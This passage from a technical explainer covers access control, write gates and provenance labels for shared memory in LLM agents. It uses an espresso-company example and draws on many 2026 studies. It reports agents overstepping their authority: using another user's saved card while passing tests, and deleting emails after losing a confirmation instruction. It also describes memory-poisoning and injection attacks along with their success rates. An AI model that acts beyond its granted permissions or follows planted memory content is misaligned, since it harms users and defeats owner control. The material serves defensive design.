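| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

The heading above the lists invited the agent to log in with them, so it is only fair to compare the two lists with each other and the two sentences with each other. The sentence that named the owner began "Earlier session for", followed by the person's name. Counting an earlier set of tasks, adding names to the sentences reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 runs. Adding names also worked when the usernames were phone numbers, so the agents weren't just matching a name with a similar username.

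When the owner came at the start of each list item instead of the end, misuse fell to 4 runs for DeepSeek Flash and 3 for Claude Sonnet 5. The two labels also differed in syntax, so position may not fully explain the drop. An instruction to use only the current user's logins was much less effective, with misuse in 13 runs for DeepSeek Flash and 25 for Claude Sonnet 5. However, when all the stored logins were correct, agents given the owner-naming sentences completed three to five fewer tasks per model.

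Ordinary testing can miss this kind of misuse. In 29 runs, the agent used someone else's account and still passed AppWorld's official check. One agent bought the right earbuds with another user's saved card and passed all nine tests.

Naming the owner helps only if the name is correct. The researchers tested this by labelling the other person's login with the current user's name. With the name in the sentence, DeepSeek Flash used the login in 13 of 35 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19. With the name at the start of the list item, DeepSeek Flash used it in 32 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 30. The paper recommends dividing the store by user and also recording the owner from the authenticated session when the agent saves the memory. Adding owners later is unreliable. An LLM given a list of all the users identified the owner of 69% of the unnamed notes, but of none where the username was a phone number.

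## Controlling what becomes shared and what summaries inherit

Even if Dana's refund rule is labelled correctly, the assistant may copy it into a memory that every employee's session searches, or include it in a summary that no longer mentions Dana. To control this, the company needs a write gate, a check outside the model that accepts, holds or refuses an entry before the system stores or shares it. Summaries also need their own rules because they combine entries that differ in who can read them and how reliable they are.

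### The steps of a write gate

Many memory systems add whatever the agent wants to save. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues that such stores fill up with duplicates, outdated advice and contradictions. It recommends deciding whether to add, update, merge, replace, quarantine or reject each candidate. At the espresso company, a gate could work like this:

1. The server identifies the writer from the login session and records any earlier entries that the new one draws on.
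2. It stores the entry in the writer's private memory. Sharing the entry with anyone else takes a separate step, called promotion.
3. It classifies the entry as a fact, a preference, an instruction to the assistant or a procedure. Instructions and procedures need stricter checks because the agent carries them out. If the class is unclear, the gate treats the entry as an instruction.
4. When someone requests promotion, the gate checks whether the writer may publish that class of entry to that audience.
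5. It holds the entry for review if the entry could cause harm, for example by changing who gets a refund, or if it contradicts an approved entry.
6. It logs the decision, the writer and the reason.

Step 4 needs a table of rights, which the model can't change:

| Writer | Own memory | Support team's memory | Everyone's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Anything, as her own claim | Nothing | Nothing |
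| Ravi | Anything | Facts; procedures after review | Facts after review |
| Mei | Anything | Anything | Facts and approved policies |

*MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a defence for teams of agents, also separates writing from promotion. It has one check for storing an entry and another for sharing it with the team, as well as checks for retrieving it and passing it to another agent.

GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, can create shared memories about a code repository only in response to actions by contributors with write permission (GitHub, 2026). According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot stores each shared fact with citations to the code that supports it, and checks those citations against the current code before using the fact. In VS Code, a code editor that uses the same memory, personal preferences apply only to the user's own sessions.

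The write-permission rule applies to the person whose action led to the memory, but someone else may have written the text the agent was reading. Citations partly solve this problem, because checking the cited code can reveal that a planted fact is false. The espresso company could similarly require every shared refund rule to cite a passage in the manual.

### Dana's rule and Ravi's correction

Suppose Dana tells the assistant to remember that customers with a broken grinder get a full refund and keep the machine. The server saves this in her private memory as her own claim. If the assistant then tries to promote it to the support team's memory, the gate blocks it, whether the classifier labels it a fact or an instruction, because Dana isn't allowed to publish there. The refund rule can then mislead only Dana, provided that her assistant can't issue refunds.

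Her ticket is a separate entry, and Mei's searches can still return it because Mei needs to read tickets. The gate only stops the assistant from turning the ticket's claim into a shared fact.

Ravi then tries to correct the shared repair guide, which says to descale the new machine for 40 minutes. The manufacturer has cut this to 20 because a longer treatment damages the seals. Ravi is allowed to publish facts to the support team, but the gate holds his entry because it contradicts an approved one. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) tests a rule that would also hold his entry, since it quarantines any new record whose numbers conflict with those in a trusted record.

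If Mei takes three days to review the correction and 15 people a day ask about descaling, 45 people may get the wrong time. The assistant is unlikely to notice the error by itself. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that they could answer only from a shared store. When the store's only claim on a subject was false, the models repeated it in 97% to 99% of tests.

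When a true claim was also in the store, only 15% of answers gave the false value alone, though many others gave both values. The company could therefore show the support team Ravi's held correction next to the old entry, with both marked as disputed. It should do this only for writers who are allowed to publish to that audience, or Dana could cast doubt on the real refund policy by contradicting it. The evidence for showing both is limited, because every test with both claims came from a scenario in which an authoritative source later confirmed the true one.

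### Who or what makes the decision

A gate can ask the user, ask a reviewer, calculate a score or use a model as a filter.

| Method | What it can establish | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User confirmation | That this person wants to save the entry | False claims by that same person | Interruptions |
| Reviewer approval | Whether the entry is true and suitable for its audience | Errors the reviewer doesn't recognise | Delay and staff time |
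| Trust score | Whether several signals together pass a threshold | Attacks that score well | Good entries below the threshold |
| Model-based filter | Whether the text looks harmful or useless | Plausible, politely worded claims | Extra model calls and false alarms |

User confirmation works best when the text to be saved in the user's memory came from someone else. If the assistant asks Ravi whether to save a refund rule from Dana's ticket, he can refuse, but asking Dana to confirm her own rule achieves nothing. The assistant should also tell the user who will see the entry. In May, GitHub (2026) changed Copilot's prompt to specify whether a memory will be a private preference or a fact visible to all contributors.

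A reviewer such as Mei can compare Dana's rule with the policy, but can't check every memory. If the assistant saves 200 memories a day and each takes a minute to review, checking them all would take more than three hours, while checking only ten risky promotions would take ten minutes. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) warn in *APPA* that mandatory approvals also cause approval fatigue, which is another reason to keep the queue short.

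### Trust scores with badly set thresholds

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested a trust score from 0 to 1 on an agent that queries hospital records. The model that ran the agent also judged each candidate memory's safety, relevance and correctness. The software then adjusted the score for dangerous code and for phrases typical of an attack, such as an instruction to use one patient's data in place of another's. The attack set contained 101 poisoned queries, but many candidate memories were never scored, probably because an earlier check had stopped them.

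| Model | Candidate memories | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 23, with scores of 0.4 or less | None |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 151 | 69, with scores of 0.28 to 0.40 | 82, all with a score of 1.0 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the memory accepted no entries at all, so no attacks entered it. With Gemini, 54 of the 82 accepted entries were attacks. Those attacks had the highest possible score, so raising the threshold would not have kept them out, and they would also have passed a second check at retrieval. The scoring could even compare the agent's answers with the dataset's correct ones, which a real system would not have.

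Existing legitimate memories gave better protection in the same study, but that protection weakened as the agent retrieved more records per query. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 6% of the time with three records, 20% with five and 38% with ten. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 0%, 13% and 27%. A builder who increases the number of records to improve answers may therefore also cause the agent to retrieve a planted entry.

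### A stricter filter and what it costs

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested three save policies on personal assistants that handle email and calendars, across five memory systems and four models. In each of 16 attack scenarios, an outsider sent messages containing false information or hidden instructions. With no defence, the assistants stored about 98% of the planted content, and about 60% of the attacks later changed what the assistant did.

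The simplest policy asked a model whether the information would be useful later. The middle policy asked it for four scores, which code then combined:

U = 0.6 × usefulness + 0.4 × reliability

V = type × (1 − origin)

It saved an entry if U was above 0.4 and V, the vulnerability score, was below 0.6. The type score was 1.0 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The origin score was 1.0 for the user, 0.8 for a colleague, 0.5 for a client and 0.2 for an untrusted sender.

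If the model classifies Dana's refund rule as an instruction from a client, V is 1.0 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. If it also rates the rule as essential and moderately reliable, U is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the policy saves it. If the model classifies the rule as a fact, V is 0 no matter who sent it. One of the attacks was an email falsely claiming that a colleague's address had changed. As contact information from an untrusted sender, it would get a V of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Torres and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the weights by intuition.

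The strictest policy used a seven-point checklist and automatically rejected entries that could easily cause harm. A second model then checked whether the entry had manipulated the first model. The table shows how many planted memories each policy let in when the attacker used descriptive claims instead of commands. These attacks were the hardest to detect.

| Save policy | Planted memories admitted |
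|---|---|
| Usefulness only | About 80% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 97% on GPT-5.4-mini and nearly all on Gemini-2.5-Flash |
| Four scores | 70–84% on Gemini and 71% at best on GPT-5.4-mini |
| Checklist and second model | 15% on average on these three models, but 77% on Llama-3.1-8B |

Torres and colleagues also added a screen that reviewed memories again when the assistant retrieved them. With both the checklist and the screen, the average share of attacks that changed the assistant's behaviour fell to less than 12% on the three stronger models and 20% on Llama.

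The loss of usefulness was small. With one memory system, A-Mem, the checklist or the retrieval screen lowered scores on questions about an invented working week by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and DeepSeek's scores hardly changed. Tool use stayed about as accurate as before. Llama did worse because even the simplest policy made it reject many legitimate memories. The attackers didn't know about the defence, so an attacker who tailored messages to the checklist might do better.

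Ordinary prompt injection filters did poorly on the same messages. DataFilter caught none of them. PromptArmor, running on a ChatGPT model, caught 85% of the commands but only 6% of the descriptive claims, a gap like the one in MPBench between commands and plausible claims.

### Agreement between agents

A gate could also accept a claim only after several agents have reported it. This is risky in a shared store because one agent may read a false claim there and repeat it, making it appear to have two sources. Li and colleagues tested this with teams of six agents in 100 scenarios per model.

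| Rule for admitting a claim | False claims admitted, Qwen3.5-9B | True claims admitted, Qwen3.5-9B | False claims admitted, Claude Opus 5 | True claims admitted, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one cited source supports it and none contradicts it | 100% | 96% | 67% | 53% |
| A model approves it | 100% | 100% | 47% | 44% |
| Two sources remain after removing near-copies | 31% | 13% | 25% | 11% |
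| An authoritative type of source supports it and none contradicts it | 16% | 48% | 12% | 35% |

Only the rule based on the type of source admitted a much larger share of true claims than of false ones, but it still rejected more than half of the true claims. It also depended entirely on the source label. When a reworded false claim carried the label of an official register, the final answers repeated it 70% of the time.

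Knowing exactly who copied whom would not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues gave one rule this information. It rejected every copied claim, true or false, but admitted 95% of the false claims that had two independent sources. Dana and another customer could independently misunderstand the refund policy in the same way, so their agreement doesn't establish what the policy is.

### How summaries lose their origin

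A summary of Ravi's session can repeat Dana's refund rule as though it came from Ravi. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. The summary keeps the claim but loses the information about what its source entitles an agent to do with it. They built 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated a claim directly, and in the other, the same claim came from a source that couldn't authorise the later action, such as a document or an assistant's suggestion. They then had seven models write memories of the conversations using seven sets of instructions, five of them adapted from existing memory systems.

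In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one memory gave a claim more authority than its source allowed. On average, this happened to 17.8% of the unauthorised claims. Another 8.2% stayed in memory with their limits intact, and the models omitted the other 74%. When Zhan and colleagues changed one set of instructions to require the models to keep the claim, the share that gained authority rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. Requiring them to preserve the source as well reduced it to 9.9%. A memory system can therefore have a low failure rate because it omits claims rather than because it labels them properly.

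In the next test, models were given a memory and a task that called for acting on it. The table shows how often they took the action when the source authorised it and when it didn't.

| What the model received | Unauthorised actions taken | Authorised actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim alone, with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
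| The claim with its source in words and a correct authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The models couldn't tell the two cases apart without a source. A description in the text helped only a little, so the system should store the label in a separate field.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies the same failure with a deliberate attacker. An agent reads a web page with an instruction to resume a certain workflow, and its memory later records this as the user's own habit. In one test with a small model, only 8% of attacks led to an unauthorised action, but 99% of the memories recorded outside text as if it were the user's history or approval. A test that checks only for harmful actions would miss most of these memories.

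### Two rules for derived entries

A derived entry is a summary, merged fact or procedure made from earlier entries. If *d* is derived from sources *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it should inherit

Aud(d) = Aud(s₁) ∩ … ∩ Aud(sₙ)

Trust(d) = min(Trust(s₁), …, Trust(sₙ))

In other words, only people who may read every source may read the summary, and the summary is no more trustworthy than its least trusted source. For questions about policy, the company's order from lowest to highest is customer's claim, staff record and approved policy. Suppose a nightly program with access to the whole store summarises three entries about broken grinders:

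| Entry | Audience | Trust level |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's ticket, with her refund rule | Dana, support staff, administrators | Customer's claim |
| Ravi's note that the motor burnt out | Support staff, administrators | Staff record |
| A passage from the refund manual | Administrators | Approved policy |
| **Summary of all three** | **Administrators** | **Customer's claim** |

Ravi can't read this summary even though it includes his own note. Mei can read it, but her assistant may not rely on it for a refund, even though part of it came from the real manual. If the program had taken Dana's rule from her private memory instead of her ticket, nobody could read the summary, because only Dana may read that memory and only administrators may read the manual. This can't happen in Liu's personal assistant because its owner belongs to every audience, but a company's store has no such owner.

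Software can also get the intersection wrong by comparing group names, since some people may belong to both "support staff" and "administrators". It is safer to keep a list of the parent entries and require a reader to have access to each of them.

These rules predate LLMs. In 1976, Dorothy Denning described security labels as a lattice, in which data computed from two sources gets the least restrictive label that still respects both of theirs. If the labels are lists of readers, that label is the intersection of the lists. Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model covers trust, and in one version a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's trust level. Kravchenko and colleagues combine the two rules as (R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)), where R is the set of readers and t is the trust level. Combining sources therefore never adds readers or raises trust. *SPA* (2026) applies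 the same principle to text that a model produces, so an attacker can't raise a claim's trust level by getting a model to rewrite it.

### Labelling each claim separately

Applying the trust rule to a whole conversation can block most legitimate uses of memory. Zhan and colleagues gave every memory the lowest label of any source in the conversation. The models took 5.1% of unauthorised actions, but also only 5.1% of authorised ones. When each memory had its correct label, they took 5.8% of unauthorised actions and 53.9% of authorised ones.

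Xu and colleagues therefore apply the minimum separately to each claim that could affect an action, using only the sources that support that claim. In the grinder summary, the sentence from the manual would remain approved policy, and only Dana's sentence would be a customer's claim. The program would have to store the three sentences as separate entries or keep a record for each.

Each sentence has to be matched to the source that supports it. Zhan and colleagues had a model select the supporting message, and ordinary code then assigned a label based on whether that message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. The labels were correct for 98.7% of 4,453 memories and too permissive for 0.6%, or about 27. In a test of the full process, the labels reduced unauthorised actions from 59 of 350 to none, while authorised actions went from 139 to 140.

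That code treated everything the user said as authorised. The espresso company can't do this, because Dana is also a user. Its code would have to assign labels based on each person's account and what that person is allowed to decide. An attacker could also write a ticket that misleads the model about which source supports a sentence, so a refund still needs a check against the cited policy.

The audience rule is harder to apply to single sentences, because a model that has read the manual may reveal part of it in a sentence that seems to be about something else. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through LLMs an open problem and argues that, for now, developers have to assume an output carries the labels of every input. Restrictions then accumulate as one summary feeds into another, which researchers call label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues found in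 *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) that the number of tools and how they are divided among agents strongly affect label creep, but that better design alone can't prevent it.

*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced an output and drops the labels of the rest. On one agent, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9%. None of 34 attack actions got past a rule that blocked actions based on untrusted text. A company may accept that miss rate for repair tips, but probably not for salary data.

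### Separate summaries and explicit releases

The company can often avoid the problem by writing a separate summary for each audience. Administrators would get a summary of all three grinder entries, support staff would get a summary of the ticket and Ravi's note, and Dana would get a summary of her ticket alone. The program has to write each summary using only the sources that audience is allowed to read, because deleting sentences from the full version may leave information from the manual in the remaining sentences. This takes three model calls instead of one and leaves three summaries to keep up to date when a source changes.

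Another option is an explicit release, in which an authorized person widens an entry's audience or raises its trust level. Mei could release the manual's sentence about broken grinders to support staff. Under Liu's rules, summaries made from a released entry don't inherit the release, so a new summary that includes the sentence would be restricted to administrators until Mei released it too. If any of a summary's sources are unknown, the rules require the system to quarantine the summary or not create it.

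Releases that raise trust need similar limits. Xu and colleagues tie each one to a specific user, target, type of action and scope. If Mei approves a €180 refund for Dana's grinder, the approval shouldn't cover another customer's machine. In their tests, agents could use outside information for reading, but needed a recorded confirmation for anything with an external effect, such as a purchase.

In a study of single agents, no unauthorised high-risk action succeeded while the provenance labels and confirmations were intact. When 20% of the labels were missing, all attacks still failed, but the success rate for legitimate actions fell to 81.4%. When 10% of the confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The study didn't fully test memory shared between tenants.

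Kravchenko and colleagues offer a way to use untrusted text without adding it to the agent's main session. The agent reads the text in a temporary branch, which can return only values of a permitted form. For example, a branch that reads Dana's ticket could return "motor fault" or "other fault", and her sentence about refunds would not enter the main session. Dana can still lie about the fault, so the returned value is still only her claim unless someone confirms it. Across 1,320 test runs with the full system, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks.

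### Permissions that nobody gave

In February 2026, an email agent deleted more than two hundred messages that its owner had only asked it to review. According to *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026), when the agent compacted its context, it lost the owner's instruction to confirm before acting. The paper calls it "authorization laundering" when an agent's own memory creates or keeps a permission that the real history doesn't support, which can happen without an attacker.

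In one of their examples, a buyer is allowed to spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a supplier. A later amendment limits this to lunches. A purchasing record then lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments", although that record can't grant permission. The agent adds the category to its memory and later orders $6,000 of refreshments.

Cerruti and colleagues tested seven models as memory writers in purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. Another model then received only the finished memory and a request. Each permitted request was paired with a nearly identical forbidden one, and a hidden record of the real permissions determined which of the two was permitted.

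| How the agent kept its memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once from the full history | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, updated after each session | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, written once from the full history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Structured records, updated after each session | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Structured records, rebuilt from the full history every three updates | 4.3% | 96.0% |

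Updates were worse because the model writing the memory received only its previous memory and the newest messages, so an early mistake stayed in place. When the structured memory wrongly showed a permission, the second model acted on it in 99% of trials. After Cerruti and colleagues corrected the memory, it did so in only 1 of 390 trials. Using a different model to act on the same memories made almost no difference.

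Some errors came from treating a later mention of an old permission as a new grant. In a controlled test on purchasing, two such mentions raised the rate of false permissions from 0.5% to 17.5%. Other errors occurred when an update meant to remove a permission failed and left it active. The agent's own activity log could also cause errors. When the agent's actions were added back into the history, the memory writers created 171 permission records based only on those log lines, compared with 4 in a control test.

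Source filtering kept a permission only if everyone it cited had the right to grant permissions. This reduced unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate actions also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2% overall and to 28% in finance, because the filter deleted valid permissions that cited both the approver and a colleague. Applying the lowest trust level to a whole summary has the same drawback.

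Even with the filter, memory wrongly showed permission for 5.4% of unauthorised requests. In these cases, the record cited a real approver but gave the wrong scope or expiry date, or omitted that the approver had withdrawn permission. Checking provenance can't catch these errors because the source is genuine.

The other defences had their own problems:

- **An event log**, from which code worked out the current permissions, reduced unauthorised actions from 23.4% to 9.3%. Legitimate actions fell from 93.0% to 68.6%, mainly because the model failed to record some events.
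- **An instruction to record only permissions from authorised approvers** reduced unauthorised actions from 45.9% to 11.8% in finance but raised them from 10.5% to 20.4% in cybersecurity, where it caused more updates to fail.
- **Rebuilding from the full history** worked best overall but used up to three times as much input. Its timing also mattered. In a small purchasing test, 2.5% of unauthorised requests went through when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, but 48.1% did when two more updates followed it.

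The espresso company can avoid much of this by keeping permissions out of the assistant's memory. If Mei lowers Ravi's refund limit from €200 to €100, an old summary may still contain the €200 limit. The refund system should store the limit and check it each time Ravi's assistant requests a refund, regardless of the summary.

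## Checking permission at every query

The access list copied onto a chunk can go out of date, just as an old summary can contain a refund limit that Mei has since changed. The application therefore has to check permission again each time someone asks a question.

Suppose Mei wants help with the salary document and shares it with Ravi by name. The loader indexes the document at 09:00, and Mei removes Ravi's access at 10:00. At 10:05, Ravi asks the assistant what the support manager earns.

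| Time | Event | List copied onto the chunks | List on the file server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The loader indexes the document | Administrators, Ravi | Administrators, Ravi |
| 10:00 | Mei removes Ravi | Administrators, Ravi | Administrators |
| 10:05 | Ravi asks his question | Administrators, Ravi | Administrators |

With index-time authorization, the system sets an entry's read permissions when it stores the entry. An assistant that relies on these permissions finds Ravi's name on the chunk and quotes the salary. The permissions were correct at 09:00, but Ravi had lost access by the time he asked at 10:05. With query-time authorization, the system checks whether the principal may read the entry now, before the model sees it. The file server has the current list, so a check there would refuse him.

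Security engineers call this flaw "time of check to time of use". A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts on the old result. The flaw affects actions as well as reading. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a coding agent with two sessions working on the same file. One session queued a change for approval, and the other then saved a newer version. When the queued change ran, the software confirmed that the user, file path, operation and permission version were valid but didn't check whether the file had changed, so it overwrote the newer version. In a separate test, tying each approval to one version of the file blocked all 160 conflicting writes.

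Checking permission once at the start of a long task leaves the same gap. If an agent checks Ravi's access at 09:55 and searches at 10:05, it uses a permission that Mei has since withdrawn. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes prompt injection from the problem of keeping permissions correct while agents retrieve data and delegate tasks.

### The steps of a correct request

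For Ravi's question, the server should do the following:

1. **Authenticate the user.** Ravi logs in, and the server creates a session for him.
2. **Take the identity from the session.** If Ravi types "I am Mei", the search still runs for Ravi. Like the function for saving memories, the model's search function shouldn't accept a user name.
3. **Look up his current groups.** A list saved when he logged in may be out of date.
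4. **Search for candidates.** The search returns the IDs of the nearest entries, without their text. It can use the copied access lists to skip most of the forbidden ones.
5. **Check each candidate with the current authority.** The file server decides about files and the ticket system about tickets. The application drops any candidate that doesn't get a clear yes.
6. **Build the prompt.** The application fetches the text of the permitted entries and passes it to the model.
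7. **Log the request.** The log needs the user, the entry IDs, the decisions and the time. It doesn't need the text, which would create another copy to protect.

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026; not the Thornton who tested graph-based retrieval) describes a similar sequence. Its gate uses a document's label and the requester's role and relationships, but never the document or the wording of the request. It can decide from the ID before any text leaves the store, and rephrasing the question can't change the decision. The gate also returns the rule behind each decision, which is useful for the log.

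Their tests show why checking a role is often not enough. They built a synthetic clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, then checked all 2,520 pairings of person and document. In 367 of them, the person had the right role but no assigned relationship with the document's subject, such as a doctor requesting a document about another doctor's patient. A check of roles alone would have allowed all 367. Dana's tickets need an owner field for the same reason.

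The check also has to cover earlier turns of the conversation. Suppose Ravi asked about one salary at 09:30, when he still had access. Chat applications usually send the earlier conversation to the model with each new message, so the salary chunk may still be in the prompt at 10:05, even without a new search. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) calls this context accumulation and recommends checking authorization on every turn. Ravi has already read the first answer, but the chunk may contain salaries he never asked about. The application can store the IDs of retrieved entries with the conversation and remove from the prompt any entries he can no longer read. It also has to remove the assistant's earlier answers based on those entries, since they may repeat the same figures.

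### Whose rights the search uses

All of these checks can pass and still protect nothing if the search runs under a service account, an account that belongs to a program. The assistant's account can probably read every file, because it has to serve Mei as well as Ravi. When a request comes from that account, the file server checks whether the assistant may read the salary document, and always allows it. Arceo and Narsing warn that agents often call tools with their own credentials instead of the user's. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, in which Ravi reads data through the assistant's rights.

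An agent can receive authority by delegation from a user or through its own managed identity, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) explains. Industry guidance cited there recommends a dedicated identity with a specific scope for each agent. The company can follow that advice and still respect Ravi's limits by requiring both permissions:

Allowed = rights(Ravi) ∩ rights(assistant)

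The assistant's own access rights limit what it can retrieve for any user. If nobody needs it to answer questions about pay, it shouldn't have access to the salary document, even when Mei asks. When Ravi makes a request, his rights also limit what the assistant can retrieve.

A service account that isn't restricted to the user's permissions is likely to expose a lot of data. The same paper cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. Another vendor found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, so asking someone to confirm each access may be a weak safeguard.

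A job that writes a nightly summary doesn't run on behalf of a user, so it can't use a user's permissions. It has to run under its own account, with access only to the sources it needs. The rule for derived entries should determine who can read the summary.

The checks also have to run on a server that the user can't change. If the program on Ravi's laptop runs the search and applies the filter, he can modify it to skip the filter. Arceo and Narsing therefore put the whole cycle of model calls and tool calls on the server, which slows calls to tools that could have run on the laptop.

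### Why the model should not decide

Putting the access rules in the prompt and telling the model to withhold anything Ravi isn't allowed to see is risky, because the model has to receive the salary document before it can decide to withhold it. A cleverly worded question might then get the figures out. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that authorization has to be deterministic and happen outside the model, though a model can help people write and review the policy.

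For agents that query databases, *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) also places the permission checks outside the model and before the query runs. It adds that a clarifying question can leak information. Suppose Ravi asks about "the Berlin plan", and the assistant asks whether he means the Berlin opening or the Berlin redundancies. He then knows the company is planning redundancies, although he hasn't opened anything. The application has to remove the options he isn't allowed to see before it asks him to choose.

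*ARBITER* (2025) tested an alternative in which an LLM is given a description of each role and classifies messages. It also added the role to the query before creating the embedding, which makes suitable results more likely but doesn't guarantee them. This AI-driven filter, mentioned earlier, did worse than a simple fixed one. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, its accuracy was 85%, or about 58 errors in 389 queries.

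A model could instead write the access labels once, and ordinary code could then make every later decision. Thornton and colleagues tested this with six models in seven configurations, all of which made the policy worse. The models gave 78% to 86% of documents the right sensitivity level, but the worst configuration reproduced only 23% of the access lists. When a model labelled the same documents five times with identical instructions, 13 to 124 access decisions changed, depending on the configuration.

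In a test of 214 cases based on court decisions about HIPAA, the US health privacy law, the most accurate configuration was right 87.8% of the time but allowed 11 of the 20 prohibited disclosures. A model can often work out a document's sensitivity level from the text because the level describes the content, but a salary table doesn't state whether Mei has shared it with Ravi.

### Filtering before or after the search

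A pre-filter removes forbidden entries before or during the similarity search. A post-filter removes them after the search but before the application calls the model. The open-source permission systems OpenFGA and SpiceDB support both methods. With a pre-filter, the application asks the permission system for the IDs of all documents Ravi may read, then passes those IDs to the vector store as a filter. With a post-filter, the application searches first, then sends the IDs of the results to the permission system in one batch.

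| | Pre-filter | Post-filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | List what the user may read, then search only that | Search everything, then check the results | Search using copied access lists, then check the results at the source |
| Suits | Users who may read a small part of a large store | Users who may read most of the store | Large stores whose permissions change |
| Main cost | Listing thousands of documents | Fetching extra candidates | Maintaining two mechanisms |
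| Typical failure | The list is out of date | Too few permitted results remain | Newly permitted entries stay hidden until the copied list changes |

AuthZed's *Access Control in RAG with Pinecone and SpiceDB* explains that a pre-filter takes longer as the number of documents a user can read increases, while the time for a post-filter depends on the number of search results. Mei can read almost everything, so listing it all for each of her questions would be wasteful, but Dana's list would contain only the public guides and perhaps six tickets.

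OpenFGA recommends fetching two to three times as many candidates as needed when using a post-filter. That works if the user may read at least a third to a half of the results. Suppose Dana may read only a tenth of them, and each result has the same independent chance of being permitted. From 20 results, she gets

20 × 0.1 = 2

permitted ones on average. The chance that she gets none is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

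or about 12%. To have a 95% chance of at least five permitted results, the application would have to fetch about 90.

In practice, the chances aren't independent. If Dana asks about descaling, nearly all the results will be public guides. If she asks about refunds, most may be other customers' tickets, and the filter could remove all 20 even though a permitted policy was in 21st place. A test that averages over all subjects could miss this failure. The application can keep fetching results until it has enough, but it needs a limit, or a question about salaries, which Dana isn't allowed to see, would make it search the whole store.

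Using both methods avoids most of these losses. If the copied access lists are correct for 98% of what the search returns, the check at the source leaves an average of 19.6 out of 20 results. It also removes the salary document that Ravi's outdated entry would otherwise let through.

### Why filters can make the search less accurate

A search of the HNSW graph described earlier finds entries by moving between neighbouring nodes. If the search skips forbidden nodes, it may be unable to reach some of the permitted ones. If a random tenth of the entries are permitted, a node with 16 links has 1.6 permitted neighbours on average, and about 19% of such nodes have none (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19).

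The search can instead pass through forbidden nodes without returning them. This keeps the graph connected, but the search has to visit more nodes and may reach its limit before finding enough permitted entries. When a user has permission to read only a few thousand entries, comparing the question with each of them is often simpler, and it is exact and still fast.

Liu, who proposed the audience rule, cites research by Chronis and colleagues showing that filters break the recall assumptions of approximate indexes. Arceo and Narsing, however, write that filtering inside the vector search maintains perfect recall at any size of store, while filtering afterwards gets worse as the store grows. They are right to recommend filtering during the search, but builders shouldn't assume that an approximate index has perfect recall. They should measure recall for the users with the fewest rights, because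 an average over all users can hide poor recall for those users.

Even a filter inside the database may run after the search. In the HoneyBee experiments described earlier, PostgreSQL applied row-level security after its approximate search, which caused the same shortage of results as a post-filter.

### Whether a post-filter is safe

Pan (2026), in *Vector Store Access Control*, calls filtering after retrieval "security theater" because the forbidden documents are already in the model's context window by then. OpenFGA, by contrast, describes it as the most common approach and says that it ensures the model sees only permitted documents. The disagreement is really about when the filter runs:

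- **After the search but before the model call**, the filter keeps forbidden text out of the prompt. Pan's objection doesn't apply, even though Pan uses it against this kind of filter.
- **After the model has read the text**, the filter is too late. Removing a salary from the answer won't necessarily remove a sentence based on it, such as one saying that the support manager earns more than Ravi.

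Liu's experiments support this distinction. In the 10,000 test histories described earlier, a post-filter that ran before the model call kept every forbidden entry out of the prompts.

The survey cites a result that seems to contradict this, from a 2026 paper by Rohith Namboothiri, in which searching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorized context in 86.1% of base queries. That figure probably counts forbidden text that the search fetched before the filter removed it, since a working filter before the model call would have kept all such text out of the final prompt, as in Liu's tests. It shouldn't be read as the share of answers that leaked something.

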